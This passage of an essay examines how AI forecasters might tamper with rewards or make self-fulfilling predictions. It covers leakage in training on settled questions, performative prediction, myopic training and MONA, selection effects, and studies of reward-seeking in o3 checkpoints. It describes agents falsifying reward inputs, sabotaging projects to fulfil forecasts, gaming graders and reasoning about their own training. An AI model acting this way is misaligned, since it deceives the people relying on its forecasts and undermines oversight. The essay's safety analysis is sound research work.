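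"Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning" divides reward tampering into three types. An agent can change the program that calculates the reward, influence the human feedback that trains this program, or falsify the program's input. Heating a thermometer is the third type, and pressuring a reviewer resembles the second. The paper illustrates false input with a simulated grid where an agent earns reward for bringing diamonds to a goal area. The reward program receives only a view of the squares around the agent, and the agent can in effect tape a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. When the agent relies on the same camera to find its way, it has some reason to keep the view clear. A forecaster has less reason to protect a rain gauge, because it no longer needs the reading once it has submitted its forecast.

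Everitt and Hutter don't expect locks and encryption to keep working as agents become more capable. They prefer to remove the motive for tampering by basing the reward on what the agent currently believes rather than on what the camera shows. A fake diamond then earns nothing, because the agent knows it is fake. This works better for an agent that moves diamonds than for one that makes forecasts. If a forecaster's own belief about Saturday's rain replaced the gauge, the score would test whether it reported what it believed, but not whether the belief was right. To teach the forecaster anything about rain, the principal needs an outside record, which somebody may be able to manipulate.

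The human cases show that people can be quick to tamper with a record they can reach when there is a reward for it. They are a poorer guide to when an AI would be tempted. A bettor gains most from an unlikely result, and the Paris trader made about 180 times the stake because the market had priced the result as almost impossible. But an honest forecaster that was already 99.4% sure of the outcome that evening could have raised its expected quadratic score by only about 0.01 by guaranteeing it.

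The forecaster has the most incentive to tamper with the record when a confident forecast is about to fail. If it forecasts a 90% chance of rain and the day stays dry, it scores −0.62, but pouring water into the gauge would raise its score to 0.98. A principal can partly prevent this by shutting the system down once it has submitted its forecast, which an exchange can't do to its customers. The system could still leave a program running or arrange for somebody else to act, so the principal also has to check what it did before the shutdown.

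People and AI agents can manipulate different records. An AI agent would have to hire a person to heat an airport sensor with a hair dryer. But an agent with a trading account could push the price of Bitcoin as easily as a person could, and one with a browser can edit a web page. Fear of prosecution probably deters most people from tampering with airport sensors. The nearest equivalent for a model in training is a penalty, but a penalty works only if somebody detects the tampering, and it could also teach the model to tamper less visibly.

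Even if the AI cannot alter any record, traders may be able to, and a developer who takes questions from a prediction market inherits any manipulation of the answers. A model trained on the original five-minute Bitcoin contract could have improved its score by learning to spot when somebody was about to push the price. Its forecasts of the record would have been more accurate, but the principal would have learned little about where Bitcoin was going.

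## Can a forecaster be trained only on events that are already settled?

A developer can reward a model for forecasting events that are already settled, provided the model doesn't already know what happened. Nothing an AI writes today can change who became prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025, or last year's elections, share prices and bank failures. These were among the least safe events to reward a forecaster for predicting when a forecast could still affect them, but they are now as safe as an asteroid pass next week.

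Language models suit this method because each has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which its training text contains almost nothing. If an event happened just after the cutoff, the developer can look up the outcome, but the model still has to predict it.

### How the training works

The developer first collects questions that were settled after the cutoff. Prediction markets supply some, each with a recorded answer, but too few for large-scale training. For *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write up to three questions from each of about 248,000 news articles. They kept 52,183 of the resulting 745,000. A typical question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025.

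A model's training data may include events after its stated cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that it knew of no such meeting, but gave the correct date, 15 November, when they told it that its cutoff was November. The date may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, since its parameters can't contain anything later.

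The developer then picks a date before the event was settled and gives the model only documents from before that date. In some systems the developer chooses the documents, and in others the model searches an archive itself. The model reasons in writing and states a probability, and a program scores it against the stored answer.

The last step is reinforcement learning, usually with a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning behind answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to repeat the rest.

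Standard GRPO also divides the scores in each group by their spread, which can undo a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model says 85% in one attempt and 95% in another. If the event happens, the 95% forecast has the lower Brier penalty, by 0.02. If it doesn't, the 85% forecast does, by 0.18. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, so without the division these differences cancel on average and the model stays near 90%. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences the same size, so training favours the 95% forecast nine times out of ten and the forecasts drift towards certainty. In Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts in the bands 0–10% and 90–100%, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without it. Developers of forecasters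 now usually leave the division out.

Even when events are settled, a forecaster may be able to exploit the program that scores its answers. The Ukraine question has a free-form answer, so Chandak and colleagues used a second language model to judge whether each answer matched the true one. A forecaster could in principle learn to word wrong answers so that this judge accepts them, although manual checks found the judge right at least 95% of the time. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) avoided this risk by using yes-or-no questions and looking up the outcomes with a model that never saw the forecasts. That model's mistakes add noise to the scores, but the forecaster can't cause them.

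### What the training has achieved

The 2025 system used 10,000 questions from Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. Its developers showed the model each question once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it could use outcomes it had already learned. The *Future-as-Label* system used far fewer questions and a larger model.

In both systems, the developers retrieved the documents. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model that does its own searching, and asked it about each event on several dates, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks.

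| System | Starting model | Training questions | Brier before | Brier after | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1, 14B version | 110,000 | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.151, Polymarket's prices |
| Turtel and colleagues (2026) | Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211, a model seven times larger |
| Ye and colleagues | GLM-4.5-Air | 1,028, on several dates | 0.731 | 0.626 | 0.624, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

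Each row uses a different set of test questions, so the rows aren't comparable. The last row also adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores range from 0 to 2.

To measure where their gain came from, Ye and colleagues also gave other models the articles that the trained and untrained versions had found. The trained version's articles lowered the other models' penalties by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained versions read the same articles, the trained one's penalty was about 0.06 lower, so the model mostly learned how to turn evidence into a probability.

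Companies have adopted the method, including the forecasting startup Mantic, which describes its first attempt in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Training on about 10,000 settled questions raised an open model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with the best general models of the time. On this scale, answering 50% to everything scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The training questions ran to December 2025 but the test questions came from spring 2025, so the model could have learned facts in training that helped it on the test. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports that Mantic's newer agent is about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at medium effort and costs a fifteenth as much per forecast.

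### When the answer leaks

The weak point of the method is leakage, which occurs when the model reads information from after the forecast date. Search engines can exclude pages published after a given date, and many developers have relied on this filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested it on 393 settled questions from Metaculus, collecting about 100 pages for each. On Google, 41% of the questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, and 71% had at least one that contained a strong hint. On DuckDuckGo the figures were 55% and 81%. A language model graded the leakage, and its grades exactly matched those of human reviewers on 76% of a sample. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

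The date filter let through later information in several ways. One question, opened in 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter returned a missile database from 2017, to which editors had added launches until 2023, and an article from 2016 with a sidebar linking to news of a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO's membership, a page marked as last updated in 2020 included Finland's accession in 2023. Omissions could also reveal an answer. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and included no war, which made it almost certain that none had begun by 2024.

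El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions whose answers had leaked. With only clean pages, its Brier penalty was 0.242, about the same as the 0.244 it got with no pages. With the leaky pages, it was 0.108.

The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A developer looking for settled questions in 2025 would find this one, because she died in 2022. But a model that knows the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is no without knowing she died, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one widely used set had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for a similar reason. Questions written from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly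 report things that happened. For example, someone would only think to ask whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit if police had already found one there.

A leak distorts what the model learns, but it doesn't give the forecaster any influence over the event. In a causal diagram, it adds the path outcome → later article → forecast → score, and every arrow still points away from the outcome. Suppose a model finds the answer for the 41% of questions where Google leaked it and says 50% to all the others. It would average a Brier penalty of about 0.15, roughly what Polymarket's prices scored in the table, without forecasting anything. Training would reward it for searching for pages published after the outcome and for being certain when it found one. Once deployed, it would find no such pages and might treat a rumour as a result. A developer who tested it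 on equally leaky questions would also overrate it.

Chandak and colleagues found that more than 40% of the questions that had passed their first checks contained the answer in their wording. Training a model on 30,000 questions without removing these leaks made it worse at forecasting, while training it with the leaks removed made it better. Training on 10,000 carefully filtered questions improved forecasting more than training on 30,000 with only the leaks removed.

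The best remedy is to give the model a frozen archive instead of a live search engine. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news sites and, to be safe, withheld everything from the last month before an event was settled. Filtering the results of a live search is less reliable. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed a strict filter and found that 1.37% still stated a fact from after the cutoff. If such results were spread evenly, a forecaster that read 50 search results would have about a one in two chance of seeing at least one of them.

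### Does the skill carry over?

A developer who wants a model to forecast elections can train it on past elections, so it doesn't have to learn about politics from an unrelated subject like the weather. But a model with a training cutoff a year ago can train only on events that were settled within that year, which rules out most questions about the next decade. Each new model also makes the existing questions useless, because its training text contains the answers. Paleka and colleagues note that the gap between a model's training cutoff and its release is shrinking.

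A forecaster can instead be trained on questions that are still open. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a system called FutureWorld that does this. Unlike forecasts of settled events, these forecasts could influence the outcome, unless the developer hides each one until the event is settled or asks only about events that forecasts can't affect, such as the weather. In the second case, it matters whether the forecaster's skill carries over to events that forecasts can affect.

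Some of what a model learns in training carries over to other subjects. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained only on sports scenarios also made smaller errors on healthcare scenarios, where it had to estimate facts about patients and treatments from a few observations. Chandak and colleagues found that training on news questions made a model's confidence more accurate on tests of general knowledge and science, which don't involve forecasting. The training also made the model's long-range forecasts, on events up to 2028, contradict each other less, though nobody can score those forecasts for accuracy yet.

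Calibration seems to transfer to new subjects more easily than subject knowledge does. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) tested how well models trained to judge management research could judge research in other fields. In economics, one was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for a model trained on economics. The gaps between these models and the specialists ranged from 22 to 33.5 percentage points. Judging research is a different task from forecasting, and a model can fall short of a specialist and still have improved through its training.

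Smaller differences between training and testing can matter too. Training on free-form questions alone did not improve Chandak and colleagues' model on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so they added 2,000 yes-or-no questions to the training data. When Ye and colleagues applied the same training method to their own starting model, its Brier penalty on one test rose from 0.731 to 0.765. The method teaches a model to use documents chosen for it, but in this test the model had to search for its own, and it searched and read less than it had before training.

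Accuracy in one subject also doesn't show how accurate a model will be in another. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports an accuracy index that averages 63.2 for health questions but only 49.8 for weather, one of the safest subjects. None of these experiments trained a model only on physical events and then tested it on elections or markets. Alexander lists how forecasting success declines on unfamiliar kinds of questions as an open problem. But a developer can measure this safely by training a model on weather and testing it on elections that are already over.

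### Does the good conduct carry over?

A model's forecasts change nothing while it trains on settled events, but they do affect events once people use them. Hudson lists this shift as one of four ways a model might come to exploit its influence even if nobody trains it to.

Hudson gives an example of what could go wrong. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. Suppose the developer trains two models on records from before the hospital used forecasts, when such patients got no extra care. Both models learn to predict 90% for these patients, and both earn the same score.

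In the hospital, the first model still predicts what would happen if nobody reacted. It reports a 90% chance of death, so the patient gets extra care and the chance falls to 20%. The forecast scores poorly, with an expected Brier penalty of 0.65, but the patient will probably live. The second model, like the forecaster that understated the hurricane's danger, picks the report with the best expected score. It reports exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and will probably die, but the model's expected penalty is only 0.13.

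The usual reply is that training on settled events gives a model no incentive to choose forecasts for their effects. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, and choosing forecasts this way never raised it. *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raised the worry that a system trained on fixed data might manipulate people once it starts to interact with them. A commenter answered that the reward puts no pressure on the system to manipulate anyone.

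In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes add an argument from simplicity. Both kinds of model have to estimate how likely the event is. The first then reports that probability, while the second must also calculate which report would score best. On settled events this extra step never changes the answer, so training does not reward it.

This reply is convincing about the forecasting stage, but that is seldom a model's only training. Mantic and the other developers started from models that already had extensive training of other kinds, often including reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Experiments on reward-seeking suggest that a model can learn to seek high scores in general, and rewarding it on settled events would not remove that habit if it already had it. A capable model also would not need trial and error to discover that forecasts can fulfil themselves, because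 the text it learned from includes many accounts of bank runs and market panics.

A developer can also bring the incentive back by accident. Hudson's second route is selection, which can restore the incentive even if no training step rewards influence. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a forecaster on settled questions, publishes live forecasts from all ten, and keeps the version with the best record. If one version happens to nudge events towards its forecasts, the company is more likely to keep it. Choosing between versions on settled questions, as Ye and colleagues did, avoids this. Continuing to train on published live forecasts would reward the influence directly.

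A developer can't tell from the scores in the table which kind of model the training produced, but could test for it by giving a forecaster trained only on settled events two versions of each simulated case. In the first version nobody reads the forecast, and in the second the instructions describe who will read it and how they will react. If the model forecasts 90% for the hospital patient in the first version and 70% in the second, it is probably choosing its forecast to get a better score.

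Cases with two honest answers would test for a subtler preference, for whichever honest answer scores higher. Rubi and Johannes imagine an event that has an 80% chance if the forecast says 80% and a 30% chance if it says 30%. Under the quadratic rule, the first answer scores 0.68 and the second 0.58. A model that only reports what it believes has no reason to favour the higher score, but something else has to decide between the two answers, perhaps which one a user would rather hear. The developer can control for this by varying which answer is the good news. If the model still tends to choose the more certain answer, it is selecting for score.

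Running the same cases on the model before its forecasting training would show whether that training created the preference or left an existing one in place. Comparing larger and smaller models would show whether the preference grows with capability. If it does, finding no preference in a small model is only weak evidence that its successors will lack one. The harder problem is that a capable model may recognise a simulated hospital as a test and answer honestly for that reason.

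## Does scoring each forecast on its own remove the motive to interfere?

When a developer trains a forecaster on open questions, the outcomes may not be settled yet. One precaution is myopic training, which rewards the model for each forecast based only on that forecast's score. This removes the incentive to make later questions easier, but the model can still raise its score by making the current forecast come true.

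### Influence across questions and within one

Suppose a forecaster is asked every day from Monday to Friday whether a company's share price will close higher than it did the day before. Each outcome is close to a coin toss, so an honest forecaster expects a quadratic score of about 0.5 a day. On Monday, the forecaster instead publishes an alarming forecast, which lowers its expected score that day by 0.1. Investors panic overnight, and the exchange suspends trading for the rest of the week. The price can no longer rise, so the forecaster says 0% from Tuesday to Friday and scores 1 each day.

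If the developer rewards the week's total, Monday's forecast gets credit for a net gain of 1.9. If the developer scores each forecast alone, Monday's forecast gets only the loss of 0.1, so training discourages it. The later forecasts earn high scores, but they did not cause the suspension.

The result is different if investors react before the market closes on Monday. The alarming forecast then pushes down the price it predicts, which improves Monday's own score. Myopic training rewards this in full, just as it would reward the newspaper's AI for announcing a bank run. Even if a forecast of a recession in 2030 takes years to fulfil itself, the effect still counts towards that forecast's score.

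### The Predict-O-Matic

The alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote about both kinds of influence in 2019. His short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about the worry that a machine trained only to reduce its prediction error will learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. His companion essay, *Partial Agency*, explains why ordinary training gives such a machine little reason to manipulate later questions.

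Part of a neural network might give a slightly worse answer to one question in a way that makes a second question much easier. When the second answer scores well, training strengthens whatever produced that answer, which need not be the part that did the manipulating. Other parts of the network can give the easy answer just as well, and Demski compares them to parasites. The manipulating part still scores worse on every first question, so parts that don't give the worse answer can eventually replace it.

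Manipulation could persist if the same part happened to do both jobs, but Demski considers this arrangement fragile. He calls the usual result partial agency, meaning that the system optimises through some of its channels of influence and ignores others. A predictor with this property revises its beliefs to fit the world but doesn't act to make them true. Reinforcement learning can remove the property, because it often credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later.

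The argument depends on the network being a collection of competing parts. Demski notes that it weakens if training produces an inner optimiser, a component that pursues its own goal and directs the rest of the network. There would then be few parasites, because the same component would plan the manipulation and exploit it.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai raised an objection that applies even to a single question. A model whose goal had become lowering its recorded error might answer honestly until it had learned enough about its computer, and then output a string that exploited a flaw in the scoring program. Demski agreed that myopia may therefore be a weaker condition than optimising in one direction only. Another commenter said they would be very surprised to see such a model, because specifying the goal of changing a number in memory requires a complicated picture of the world, and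 training tends to find simpler goals. Dai replied that with varied enough data and enough computing power, the simpler goals would do worse and training would move past them. Both sides of this 2019 exchange were arguing from intuition.

### What the training update holds fixed

Whether training rewards the model for influence within a question depends on how the developer updates it. The earlier event had a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.2, so its highest-scoring report is 90%.

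Suppose the developer publishes a forecast, collects the outcomes of many such events, and retrains the model to match them. If the model first forecasts 50%, that forecast causes the event to happen 74% of the time, so the model learns to forecast 74%. The new forecast raises the frequency to 78.8%, and the next two rounds raise it to 79.76% and 79.95%. With repeated retraining, the forecast settles on 80%, the honest answer, rather than 90%.

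The difference depends on whether the update accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. Ordinary supervised learning leaves this effect out, an omission programmers call a stop-gradient. It treats the outcome *x* as fixed data and moves the forecast *p* closer to it. The Brier penalty (*p* − *x*)² then changes at the rate 2(*p* − *x*) as *p* changes, which averages 2(*p* − *f*(*p*)), where *f*(*p*) is the probability of the event given the forecast. This average is zero only at a fixed point, where *p* = *f*(*p*). A procedure that includes the forecast's effect differentiates the whole expected penalty, (*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)), so it can also lower the penalty by making the event less uncertain.

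The table shows how strongly each procedure pushes the forecast. Each number is the rate at which the penalty appears to fall as the forecast rises, so a positive number means the procedure pushes the forecast up.

| Forecast | Chance of the event | Push with the outcome held fixed | Push through the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| 80% | 80% | **0** | +0.12 |
| 85% | 81% | −0.08 | +0.06 |
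| 90% | 82% | −0.16 | **0** |
| 100% | 84% | −0.32 | −0.12 |

In their 2020 paper on performative prediction, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes leaves it unchanged. They proved that repeated retraining converges to such a model if people's reactions are mild enough. For the Brier penalty, that means a slope between −1 and 1 when the event's frequency is plotted against the forecast. If the slope is −1.5, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but a developer who moves the forecast only a tenth of the way towards each new frequency would still reach the stable forecast.

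When there are several fixed points, the model's starting forecast determines which one it reaches. In the bank-run example, a model that starts below 60% drifts down to 10%, and one that starts above 60% drifts up to 90%. The score doesn't affect this. If the upper fixed point were 91%, it would have the highest score of the three, but a model that started at 50% would still settle on 10%. The procedure can also cause harm without any motive to do so. If a model started at 65%, perhaps because its training data contained too many accounts of banking crises, its forecast would rise and make a run probable.

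### Reinforcement learning on live questions

Most of the forecasting systems in the previous section learned by reinforcement learning, which, unlike supervised learning, reinforces an output that scored well for any reason. If the developer publishes one forecast per question and compares its score with an average from other questions, training reinforces a forecast more strongly when it improved its score by influencing the event. In the 80% example, this pushes the model towards forecasting 90%, even though the developer scores each forecast on its own.

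The usual method, GRPO, can behave better because it compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose the model answers 79% in one attempt and 81% in another, and the developer publishes one of them at random. Both attempts are scored against the same outcome. If the event happens, the 81% forecast has the lower Brier penalty, by 0.008. If it doesn't, the 79% forecast has the lower penalty, by 0.032. The event happens 80% of the time on average, so these differences cancel, and training doesn't push the model away from the honest answer. Publishing the forecast does make the event slightly more or less certain, but that affects both attempts' scores alike.

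The protection disappears in a simulation that gives each attempt its own public and its own outcome. The 81% forecast then has an expected penalty 0.0024 lower than that of the 79% forecast, so training favours it. The protection also disappears when an agent can both forecast and act. An attempt in which the agent sabotages a software project and predicts a delay will outscore one in which it leaves the project alone and predicts success, even if the same missed deadline settles both forecasts.

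A developer who chooses the right training update can remove much of the reward for using forecasts to influence events, at least when the forecast is the model's only influence on them. The model may still settle on a harmful fixed point. To avoid that, training must ignore the consequences of forecasts altogether, which is a stronger requirement than myopia.

### How an outer loop brings the incentive back

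Myopia can also fail to prevent influence across questions, where by Demski's argument it should work. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this with very small learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is revealed to a learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Myopic training is meant to keep an incentive hidden while leaving it present.

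In their first test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number and removes an expected error of 1 on the first number at the next step. A learner that does this at every step has an average total error of about 1.25 per step instead of 2.

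Ordinary gradient descent passes this test. Each update moves the second guess back towards zero, because the data lie there, and is calculated without counting the later reduction in loss.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs several learners side by side and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The loop ranked learners only by their error on the last step of each interval, but their earlier guesses had already affected that error. A learner whose second guess happened to be above 0.5 scored better at the end of the interval, so the loop copied it. Many learners now failed the test, although the performance measure had not changed.

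In the second test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round and raises it in the next. The researchers trained the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training sometimes taught it to cooperate anyway. So did Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, even without an outer loop. A learner that tends to repeat its actions will often have cooperated in the previous round when it cooperates in the current one. The earlier cooperation raises the current reward, so cooperating now can appear to be what raised it.

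They also simulated a system that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts what users click on. The system could raise its score by learning users' tastes, changing them, or driving away users who were hard to predict. Recommenders with the outer loop changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. At the same level of accuracy, they also changed the mix of users more.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner moves to a new copy after every step, so another learner benefits from its manipulation. If there are more copies than steps between selections, the outer loop evaluates each learner before that learner can return to a copy it has changed. Context swapping worked in both small tests but not in the news simulation.

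Forecasters would be even harder to rotate. The method assumes that the copies don't affect each other, but all versions of a live forecaster operate in the same society and economy. A developer could move each version between unrelated subjects, such as Brazilian elections one month and Korean share prices the next, but would still have to make sure that no version benefits later from what it did.

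These experiments used learners with as few as two adjustable numbers, so they provide little evidence about how easily a language model would find a complicated manipulation. Their lesson about selection is more relevant today. The company in the previous section was running an outer loop by hand when it kept the version with the best live record, so scoring each forecast on its own inside the training run would not have protected it.

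### Myopia for agents that take many steps

An AI forecaster may take dozens of steps before it answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning credits all of them with the final score. This teaches the agent to search well, but also to leave a bug unfixed if that will make its later forecast of a delay come true. Scoring each question separately doesn't prevent this, because the interference and the forecast are part of the same question.

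MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the short-sighted training method mentioned earlier, breaks such chains. It bases the agent's reward for each step only on the immediate result and an overseer's judgement of whether the step looks useful for the future. In one of its developers' tests, a language model wrote checks for a piece of software and then wrote the software. Ordinary training taught the model to write easy checks that faulty code could pass. Under MONA, writing easy checks earned no extra reward, because passing them later didn't count towards the reward for writing them.

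If MONA were applied to a forecaster, the overseer would judge step 3 on whether leaving the bug unfixed seemed like sensible research, which it doesn't. But good research would also no longer be rewarded for its results. If an odd search turned up the decisive document, the agent would get credit only if the overseer could see beforehand that the search was promising. People want to score forecasts against outcomes partly to avoid relying on such opinions. MONA also doesn't change the last step. If the developer still scores the final forecast against the outcome, the agent can still gain from announcing a bank run.

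### Do trained models pursue the score itself?

All of these methods change what earns a reward, so they would offer less protection against a model that had come to care about reward in general and looked for it wherever it could. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for such models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems.

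The researchers define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and news articles, in which the grader prefers one way of writing code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy writes code the way its documents say the grader prefers, the model is seeking reward.

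The method needed two authorities in conflict. In early trials with only one, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style required by invented European laws, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. With two opposed authorities, the method identified the right one for each of three models built to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, on a set of short programming tasks.

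The researchers then applied the method to saved stages of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, the model's preferences changed little during the run.

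In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early stage of the model broke it 40% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% if they said that it rewarded honesty. For a late stage, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat on tests.

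The results cover coding and a few related tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. The trend also varied between tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. The attempt did not find the effect. It was a project for a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Reward-seeking may require longer training or a more capable model.

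A developer who builds a forecaster from a model like the late o3 stage may therefore be starting with a reward-seeker. The developer could adapt the method to find out, by training one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards bold forecasts and users want cautious ones, and another copy on documents in which these preferences are reversed. If each copy's forecasts shifted towards what its documents described the grader as rewarding, the model would be forecasting to satisfy the grader. A model is less likely to recognise this as a test than a hospital scenario in a prompt, because it learns the grader's preference during training.

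Some models also consider effects beyond the current question without prompting. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found a model reasoning that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that its developers shared. But a forecaster that reasoned this way could accept a lower score today to affect its own future training, even though myopic scoring doesn't reward this.

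### Why training on many kinds of question may matter

Dai argued that varied training would eventually favour a model that cares about its score. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), a mathematical framework by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, supports part of this argument. It describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the amount of computing held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

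Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates. In a single environment, all 1,000 can reinforce both a trick that works only there and a general habit of asking what the grader wants. If the developer spreads the updates evenly over 100 environments, only ten can reinforce each local trick, while all 1,000 can still reinforce the general habit. The habit can therefore come to dominate even if it starts out much rarer. *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy model of this competition, finds that the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the environments must be for it to dominate. The boundary at which it does so is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

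Training a forecaster on subjects as varied as weather, elections, prices and court cases need not favor reward-seeking over honest reporting. Honest reporting also works on all of them, as long as the scoring rule is proper and the forecast can't affect the outcome. Reward-seeking does better only where the score is unreliable, for example because a language model grades answers carelessly or a leaked article reveals the result. If many sources have different kinds of flaws, the forecaster gets little practice at any one trick but a lot of practice at looking for flaws. Varied scoring errors are therefore more of a worry than varied subjects.

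The habit is hard to spot in a forecaster because thinking about the scoring is part of the job. A forecaster asked whether a gauge will record a millimetre of rain should consider whether that gauge reads low, since the question is about what the gauge records. The same reasoning becomes dangerous when a model considers how its actions or its forecast could change the record.

A trait can also spread without raising the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Leaving aside changes to the trait itself, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and relative success. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and each round of training gives those attempts 1.1 times the weight of the others. Their share rises to 10.9% after one round, to half after 23 rounds and to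 90% after 46.

The equation doesn't depend on why those attempts did better. In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train a simple policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The researchers added a trait that was correlated with this quality but had no effect on the reward, and it became more common during training, while traits with a negative correlation became rarer.

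This weakens the earlier reply that training on settled events can't encourage a model to choose forecasts for their effects. The attempts in which a model thinks about the grader might also be the ones in which it reads the question most carefully, so rewarding them could reinforce both habits. This isn't inevitable. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motives that training might favour, none of them certain to arise. A forecaster might instead want to be the version that its developer keeps, which would give it a reason to consider more than its score on any single question.

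A developer can check for hitchhiking during training by marking which attempts reason about the grader and comparing their scores with the rest. If the marked attempts score higher on questions with clean records, the developer can find out what else they do well and reward it separately. The check misses any reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

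## Can training ignore the consequences of forecasts?

Even when a developer scores each forecast on its own, the model can settle on a harmful fixed point, and the developer can select for influence by keeping the version with the best live record. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper by a team led by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes a stricter design called the Scientist AI Predictor. Its training is meant to use nothing that results from releasing a forecast.

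LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, gives a football example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A member of the Brazilian team predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game. Scoring only forecasts of matches that had ended before the forecast was made would remove the player's incentive to lose, but myopic scoring would not.

### The Predictor's target

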